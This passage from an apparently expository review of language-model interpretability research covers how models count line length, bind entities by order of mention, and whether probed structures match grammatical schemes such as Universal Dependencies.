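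They tried 180 two-character sequences at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these were also code symbols or delimiters, such as >> and }}. Sequences that drew more attention away from the earlier newlines also tended to lower the probability of predicting a newline more. This is a correlation, but the @@ result is harder to explain without the proposed mechanism, because the researchers chose @@ based on how the heads behaved on other texts.

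### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same code in models with public weights. It used 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters and measured how often a model predicted a newline in the right place and how well a linear probe could read the character count.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
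| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 of 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 of 24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% to 75% across the family | 0.49 | 18 of 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 0.79 | 5 of 32 |

Model size does not explain the differences in behaviour. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right in 20% of cases, while the smaller Pythia-410M was right in 64%. T-Tech suggests that training data matter more, particularly how much formatted text they contain.

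The probe results also predict behaviour poorly. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one predicts far more newlines correctly. A model can have an accurate count and still fail to infer the line width or compare the count with it. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, predicts newlines fairly accurately despite a weak probe result. Its count may follow a curve that a linear probe fits poorly.

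In most of these models, three dimensions captured over 93% of the variance among the average vectors, and the curve again looked like a helix. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models, it made one turn in about 155 characters. That number probably reflects the test more than the models, because the test's lines ended at 150 characters and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, often makes a smooth curve of any length look like a single loop.

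T-Tech did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues did so in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Their own probe also peaked at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. They removed the three main dimensions of the average vectors at that layer and measured how many characters too early the model broke the line. At a width of 150, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions found by trained probes, which fit a helix to the count, made little difference at widths up to 150. This model therefore does not mainly depend on the directions from which the count is easiest to read.

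Todd and colleagues also tested whether a cleaner helix improves line breaking. They trained small additions to the model's weights with different objectives, using line widths up to 150, and tested them at widths up to 300.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| original | 13.5 |
| trained to predict the newlines | 4.6 |
| trained only to make the helix at layer 5 more regular | 7.3 |
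| trained only to make a linear probe read the correct count | 7.9 |
| trained to form a helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| original, with the regular helix patched in | 12.9 |

Training on the helix helped even without using the model's predictions. However, the helix did only slightly better than a linear target, so most of the gain came from a better count and little from the curved shape. Patching in the regular helix hardly helped, but the patch changed only the probe directions, which the model could largely do without. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training also improved other parts of the representation.

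With counts up to 300 included, the helix did not make a second turn, and the share of variance it explained in the original model fell from 69% to 18%. This supports the view that the single turn comes from the range of counts tested.

Language models seem to compare a count with a target in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a circuit in Llama 3.1 70B that estimates how many tokens remain before a goal, for instance when the model has to write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word. They report that the circuit's geometry follows the same pattern as in the line-breaking study, and that the model also uses the circuit when it has to infer the goal from context.

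### Binding vectors

In "Ann loves pie, Bob loves tea", a model has to keep track of who loves what. One solution is to give each name and the food that goes with it a shared label. The model can then find what Bob loves by retrieving the food with Bob's label.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such labels in LLaMA models. Their main task paired people with countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and asked for the city where each person lives. They proposed that the vector of a name or country in pair k is a sum,

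h = f(word) + b(k),

where b(k) depends only on the pair. They call b(k) a binding ID vector, and names and countries have different sets of them. These labels tell one pair from another, whereas the word-role bindings at the period distinguish roles within a sentence.

If the sum is correct, adding b(1) − b(0) to the first country and subtracting it from the second should make the model swap the two answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 texts and tested the change in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct for the original text.

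| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| those of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| those of the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The vectors also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly with the task's own vectors and 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes.

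These labels do not represent token position. When the researchers changed the rotary encoding of the two names as if they had swapped places, the answers hardly changed. But the experiments used only two or three pairs, so they could not show whether the labels encode each pair's place in the order or only distinguish the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt also found that intermediate vectors work as labels, and that the model confuses labels that are close together. Both findings would be expected if the labels lay on a scale.

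### A direction for order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found such a scale in Llama 2 7B. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". At layer 8 of 32, the vectors of the box names in this last sentence varied most along one direction, and their positions along it followed the order in which the text had introduced the boxes.

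They then moved the vector of the first box along this direction in equal steps. Each step should make the model name the next object in the list. In one example, it nearly always did:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected object | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The repeated "map" would be expected if each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction. A step can then end in the same range as the previous one, or skip a range. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. In Llama 2, interventions worked best at layers 7 to 15.

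Boxes later in a list are also later in the text, so Dai and colleagues had to separate order from token position. When they added filler words before the list, a box's position along the direction still correlated strongly with its place in the list, but hardly at all with the number of added tokens. They also wrote texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without placing the objects in the boxes. The order remained almost as easy to read, so the direction encodes order of mention even when there are no object-box pairs to bind.

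These results all concern the box names in the final sentence. Dai and colleagues did not study how the model records the order while it reads the list, or which attention heads use that order. A later paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports similar order codes in Llama 3 70B that link a character, an object and the object's state, such as what a container holds.

### Three ways to find the answer

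The experiments by Dai and colleagues show that an order code can determine the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether models normally rely on it. They compared three mechanisms for answering a question such as "What does Tim love?":

- The positional mechanism finds the place of Tim's pair in the list and retrieves the food at that place.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word "Tim".
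- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model obtained earlier by way of the word in the question.

With the reflexive mechanism, a model given "Tim loves tea" can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it back to answer "Who loves tea?". This is useful because the causal mask keeps information about "tea" out of the vector for "Tim", so the model cannot search for a name labelled with "tea".

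In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with activation patching between two texts:

| Text | Pairs, in order | Question about |
|---|---|---|
| original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Tim |
| second | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | Ann |

They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In the second text, Ann is in the second pair and loves pie. If the copied vector encodes a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original. If it encodes the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it has no effect, the answer should stay "tea".

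An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer. To check this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not occur in the original. The model then did not answer "cod", as one would expect if the vector contained a pointer to a word that the original text lacks. When they patched one layer later, it did answer "cod", so the model can name a word that is absent from the text.

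### Where the positional mechanism fails

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the copied place was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the copied place, so the model still encoded the position approximately.

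The weakness in the middle grew as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the same length. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. The weakness is smaller with fewer groups, which explains why earlier experiments with two or three pairs found the positional mechanism sufficient.

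In the middle of a list, the other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, compensate. The answer's position within its group determines which one dominates. In a group of three, such as a person, a type of music and an instrument, the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer is the first item, on the lexical mechanism if it is the last, and on both if it is the second.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

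Y(i) = w · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + [a(l) if i = l] + [c(r) if i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p, and w, a and c are fitted weights. The positional mechanism therefore supports p and the groups near it, while the other two each support only one group. The table compares the formula's predictions with those of Gemma 2 2B on new combinations of p, l and r. The score is 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

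| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| one exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A formula with one exact position does worse than equal probabilities because it gives every other group zero probability. These figures are for a model receiving three conflicting signals. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was dominant, Gemma consistently gave the answer those two mechanisms indicated, so a vague position is often harmless in ordinary text.

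It may matter more in long texts. With up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 filler tokens in total, positional information was almost absent for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text, but they did not test this directly.

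### Comparing the two codes

| | Line length | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|
| What the code counts | characters since the last newline | items or pairs mentioned so far |
| Where it is readable or effective | layers 1 and 2 in Haiku, layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B | layer 8 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layers 12 to 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B |
| Precision | within about 5 characters on average, over a range of 150 | good at the ends of a list, vague in the middle |
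| What the model compares it with | the width of earlier lines | the places of the listed items |

The line count forms in earlier layers than the order code, probably because it needs only the lengths of tokens and the position of the last newline. The model has to recognise which words are list items before it can number them. The layers are not strictly comparable, though, since the studies used different models and measured the order code at different tokens.

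The two codes also lose precision in different ways. The latents for line length cover wider ranges as the count grows, so the code becomes coarser with distance from the newline. The order code becomes vague towards the middle of the list and then recovers. Part of this recovery may occur because the last item has neighbours on only one side. Suppose a signal in the middle gives 20% to the correct item and 40% to the items on each side. Removing the items on one side raises the correct item's share to 0.2/0.6 = 33%. This is still well below the near-complete control at the end of the list, so the signal itself must also become sharper there.

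Neither code needs to represent clause boundaries. Line length is counted from newlines, which are visible tokens that can fall anywhere in a clause. A control by Dai and colleagues suggests that the order-of-mention code does not count clauses either, even though each pair in "Ann loves pie, Bob loves tea" is also a clause. They repeated a filler clause, "the PC is in Box Z", so that boxes with different ranks in the list appeared at the same token position. The direction still followed a box's rank among the distinct boxes, whereas a count of clauses would have risen with each repetition.

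## Whether the model's categories match those of grammar

Linguists disagree about which annotation scheme is right, so the labels that probes learn from are open to dispute. Some researchers have therefore fitted the same probe to rival schemes. Others have looked for categories a model forms on its own, for example by checking which kinds of grammatical error affect the same parts of the model.

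### One sentence under two schemes

Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other, which makes the trees of different languages more alike. A related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes function words such as prepositions the heads of their phrases. "The critic looked at the film" shows the difference:

```
UD                          SUD

looked                      looked
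├── critic (subject)        ├── critic (subject)
│   └── the                 │   └── the
└── film                    └── at
    ├── at                      └── film
    └── the                         └── the
```

Both trees make "critic" the subject. The verb's other dependent is "film" in UD and "at" in SUD, and neither choice is a mistake. In "The critic has looked at the film", the top of the tree would also differ, with "looked" there in UD and "has" in SUD.

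A structural probe learns to reproduce the number of links between words, so the two schemes give it different targets:

| Pair | Links in UD | Links in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| looked, film | 1 | 2 |
| looked, at | 2 | 1 |
| critic, film | 2 | 3 |
| at, film | 1 | 1 |

### The fit to each scheme in 13 languages

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT and ELMo, using both kinds of tree in 13 languages. They combined the distance and depth probes to get trees with directed links, then measured the share of words attached to the correct head.

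From layer 3 onwards, UD trees were on average easier to recover from BERT than SUD trees. The difference was 3 percentage points at layer 7 of 12, and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. It exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, SUD trees tended to be easier to recover, mainly in the first four and last two layers.

The lead depended strongly on the shape of the trees. SUD trees are usually taller (the longest path from the top has more links) because function words add levels. The difference is small in languages that use endings where English uses separate words.

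| Language | Average height in UD | Average height in SUD | Scheme with the better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD |
| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD |
| Basque | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD in some layers |
| Turkish | 3.01 | 3.37 | SUD in some layers |

Across the 13 languages, the correlation between the increase in height and UD's lead was 0.82. BERT's apparent preference may therefore have little to do with whether prepositions are heads.

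Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which adjust BERT's own weights. These did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD trees are not harder to predict in general. They may still be harder for a structural probe, which has to turn tree distances into geometric ones with a fixed linear map. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) later attributed the preferences to tree shape, probe design, morphology and annotation details such as tokenisation.

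### Categories that a probe forms without being told

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe much less information. For dependency links, the labels said only whether two words were linked, not how. The probe had 32 internal classes and gave each pair of words a score sᵢ for each class. Its answer was

P(linked) = σ(log Σ exp(sᵢ)),

which is high if at least one class has a high score. Suppose there are only two classes. A subject link with scores of 2 and −3 and an object link with scores of −3 and 2 both get a probability of 0.88. The labels would be equally satisfied if the first class covered both links, so training also rewards using many classes and assigning each pair clearly to one. If the probe then separates subjects from objects, that distinction must come from the model's vectors.

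The researchers compared the resulting classes with human categories. A score of 1 means the same grouping.

| Grouping of examples from BERT-large | Dependency links | Names, dates and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| everything in one class | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| classes formed by the probe | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| probe trained on the human categories | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The classes for dependency links matched Universal Dependencies only slightly better than putting every link in a single class did. Some other categories emerged clearly. For instance, ELMo separated people's names from other names, while BERT grouped them with the names of countries and nationalities.

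A mismatch in this test is weaker evidence than a match, because the classes also depend on how many are allowed and on the extra training terms. *Perturbed Masking* (2020), which derives trees from how words affect one another in BERT, similarly notes that its trees are not guaranteed to match human-designed syntax but may still be useful in applications.

### Clause domains that tree distance leaves out

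Some grammatical theories posit units that the dependency schemes UD and SUD do not record. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests for one such unit, the phase. In Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit. The rest of the sentence can then interact only with the phase's outer edge. A full clause is a phase, and so is the smaller unit that contains a verb, its object and its agent.

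The study uses 1,000 sets of three questions:

| Question | Inner clause | Phase boundaries that "what" crosses |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | bare | 1 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | infinitive | 2 |
| What did she think he ate? | finite | 3 |

In the intended UD trees, the inner subject ("him" or "he") is always one link from the inner verb and two links from "what". An automatic parser confirmed that the distance to the verb was constant in 98.8% of the sets and the distance to "what" in 79.4%. A probe that responded only to UD distance should therefore give nearly the same values for all three questions.

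The researchers trained structural probes on ordinary text, using 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and then applied the probes to the questions. The table shows how the estimated distances differed from those in the bare question, which were around 2 to 3. Each range covers the models' median effects.

| Pair | Infinitive | Finite |
|---|---|---|
| inner subject and inner verb | +0.08 to +0.31 | −0.29 to −0.10 |
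| "what" and inner subject | weak, positive in 10 of 13 models | +0.10 to +0.50 |

The opposite signs in the first row appeared in all 13 models, at more than half of each model's layers. According to the phase account, the subject and verb of a finite clause are close because a full clause phase contains both. In the infinitive, no clause phase contains both, and the edge of the verb's own phase separates them.

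This explanation has to assume that the effect of the shared clause outweighs that of the inner boundary, since the finite clause contains the same inner boundary. Phase theory does not specify the size of either effect, and could also have accommodated a longer distance in the finite clause. The study presents phases as one possible account and treats the reversal of sign as its main finding.

Word distance alone could explain the longer distance in the infinitive, where "to" stands between "him" and "eat". It cannot explain the shorter distance in the finite clause, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". The idea that more structure always means a greater distance cannot explain this either. Word forms might, because "he ate" is an ordinary subject–verb pair of a kind common in the probe's training data, whereas "him" is usually an object. Separate results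 for subjects such as "the student", which have the same form in all three questions, would show how much the pronouns contribute.

A control with the same main verb, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", weakens the case further. The inner subject and verb were farther apart in the infinitive in all 13 models, but the extra "to" also predicts this. In four models, the distance in the finite clause was now slightly longer than in the bare question, so the reversal that word distance could not explain did not hold in those models. This second comparison is less exact because the bare question still had a different main verb.

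### Changing the main verb's vector

To hold the words constant, the researchers used activation patching. They took the vector of a verb like "think" from a finite question and put it in place of the main verb's vector in an infinitive question, in one of the first layers. They also did the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated distances changed as the phase account predicts:

| Inserted verb | Question | "What" and inner subject | Inner subject and verb |
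|---|---|---|---|
| like "think" | infinitive | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| like "expect" | finite | −0.41 | +0.49 |

All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models. If the signs were random and independent, this would happen in about one model in 16. Inserting a different verb of the same type had smaller effects, with no consistent sign. The criterion was fairly lenient, though, because the researchers counted only the largest significant change within a band of about three layers.

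The exceptions followed two patterns. In Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, the distance from "what" changed in the wrong direction both times. In three other models, the inner subject and verb moved apart when a finite verb should have brought them together.

Clause length can't explain the changes, because patching leaves the sentence the same. Nor can any single measure of depth, since one distance grows while the other shrinks. But a main verb's vector probably carries information about the kind of clause the verb takes. A model that only distinguished finite clauses from infinitives could keep a finite subject close to its own verb and away from "what", without representing phases. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a distinction between clause types than for phases in particular. The researchers measured only distances between vectors, so their results don't show whether the model's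 predictions depend on the distinction.

### Units that respond to several kinds of agreement

Grammars also group phenomena into larger categories. "This film", "the critic praises" and "the writers admire themselves" all involve agreement, but a model could handle each separately. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do, using the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

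A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. The researchers recorded all units at the last token of each sentence. For each set of sentences, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The selection was stable, since two halves of the same set shared 63% to 95% of their selected units, compared with 1% expected by chance.

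Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the corresponding pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. When the units were set to an average activation instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so the selected units may contribute only modestly more than random ones.

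The three kinds of agreement in BLiMP shared more units with each other than with other phenomena:

| Kind of agreement | Shared within the same kind (%) | With other kinds of agreement (%) | With other phenomena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner and noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| subject and verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| anaphor ("himself", "themselves") | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Most other categories in BLiMP were less coherent. Two sets on quantifiers shared only 2.1% of their units on average, less than they shared with sets from other categories. Sets on fillers and gaps shared 13.2%.

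The low figure for fillers and gaps may be compatible with the directions that Boguraev and colleagues found, which work across seven such constructions. A direction can combine small contributions from many units, and a search for the top 1% would miss it, a limit that Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge. The transfer between constructions was also uneven. Desai and Nair summarise it as running from frequent constructions, such as questions, to rarer ones, such as "This film, the critic praised", so some members of the shared category are more central than others.

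These units are also distributed differently across layers from the syntax that probes recover. The researchers searched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and found the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement mostly in the final layers, with few syntactic units in the middle layers. The method may favour late layers because it selects units that respond to an error, whereas tree probes detect information that connects words.

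### Agreement or only number

Nearly all the English agreement pairs contrast singular with plural, although some anaphor pairs test gender. The shared units could therefore respond to number rather than agreement. Kulmizev and Nivre warn against treating agreement as a stand-in for syntax, since it is only one of several ways to mark grammatical structure, and English verbs show little of it.

The units may not even be specific to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in correct sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact. They found that 13.3% of the agreement units also responded to this change. That is a larger share than the agreement units had in common with other grammatical phenomena, and not much smaller than the share that different kinds of agreement had in common. Some of the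 overlap may therefore come from units that respond to any changed word.

Russian and Chinese, which the researchers tested in Gemma 3 4B, give a better idea of what the units have in common.

| Language | Kind of agreement | Shared with other kinds of agreement (%) | With other phenomena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | adjective and noun | 26.3 | 19.2 |
| Russian | subject and predicate | 22.3 | 15.6 |
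| Chinese | number of anaphors | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | classifier and noun | 0.5 | 2.1 |

A Chinese classifier stands between a numeral or determiner and a noun, and the choice of classifier depends on properties such as animacy and shape. The units for classifiers overlapped with those for other agreement less than chance would predict. A general category of agreement should include classifiers, unless one regards classifier choice as a matter of meaning. In Russian, agreement also involves gender, person and case, so number alone probably does not explain the overlap there. But Russian agreement units also overlapped considerably with those for other phenomena, and pairs that test word inflection formed one of the most coherent categories. Units that respond to inflected word forms, often to number, would explain the results at least as well as an abstract category of agreement.

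The researchers ablated the units for each phenomenon separately, not the shared ones. A more direct test would be to ablate the units selected for "this film" and check whether the model still chooses "praises" after "the critic". Comparing number with gender within one kind of Russian agreement would help show whether the units are specific to number.

Another comparison, also in Gemma 3 4B, covered subject–verb number agreement in 57 languages. Languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs). In a larger set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. But closely related languages also tend to have similar words and endings, which could increase the overlap even without shared syntax.

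### What a successful probe shows about a scheme

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) repeats the common caution that a probe's accuracy may not show what a model represents or uses. The choice of labels adds another problem. Buder-Gröndahl points out in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that it is unclear what it means to say that a model represents the labelled structure.

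A simple rule converts the UD tree for "The critic looked at the film" into the SUD tree by attaching the preposition to the verb and the noun to the preposition. If a model's vectors encode the UD links and the parts of speech, they therefore contain enough information for both trees. A probe could then succeed with either scheme without showing that the model uses that scheme's categories.

Probes can recover trees from models that had little chance to learn syntax. Kulmizev and Nivre describe an experiment with versions of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order. A dependency probe recovered trees with considerable accuracy, even from a baseline model trained on text made of words sampled one by one.

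A good reply to this argument is that researchers can treat a label as a hypothesis and test it where rival labels make different predictions. Passive clauses can distinguish "subject" from "agent" because their subjects are not agents, and probes trained on active clauses placed passive subjects between their two classes. Newlines that only change the formatting can distinguish paragraphs from line breaks, and a paragraph tracker in Gemma 2 did not respond to them. Sentences with varied structure can distinguish grammatical role from word position, and position gave the better fit at the period. Each test could have produced evidence against the label, which high accuracy on ordinary text could not do.

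The reply works less well for UD and SUD. Both schemes accept the same sentences and make "critic" the subject of "looked", so the choice between them may not affect next-word prediction. If so, there may be no fact about which scheme a model uses, even if a given probe fits one more easily.

Subject and agent can be distinguished by checking verb agreement and asking who performed the action. In a sentence that begins "The critic praised by the writers", the main verb should agree with its subject, "critic", but the answer to "Who did the praising?" is "the writers". If an intervention along some direction changed which noun the verb agrees with but didn't change that answer, "subject" would be a better label for the direction than "agent", regardless of which labels the probe was trained on.
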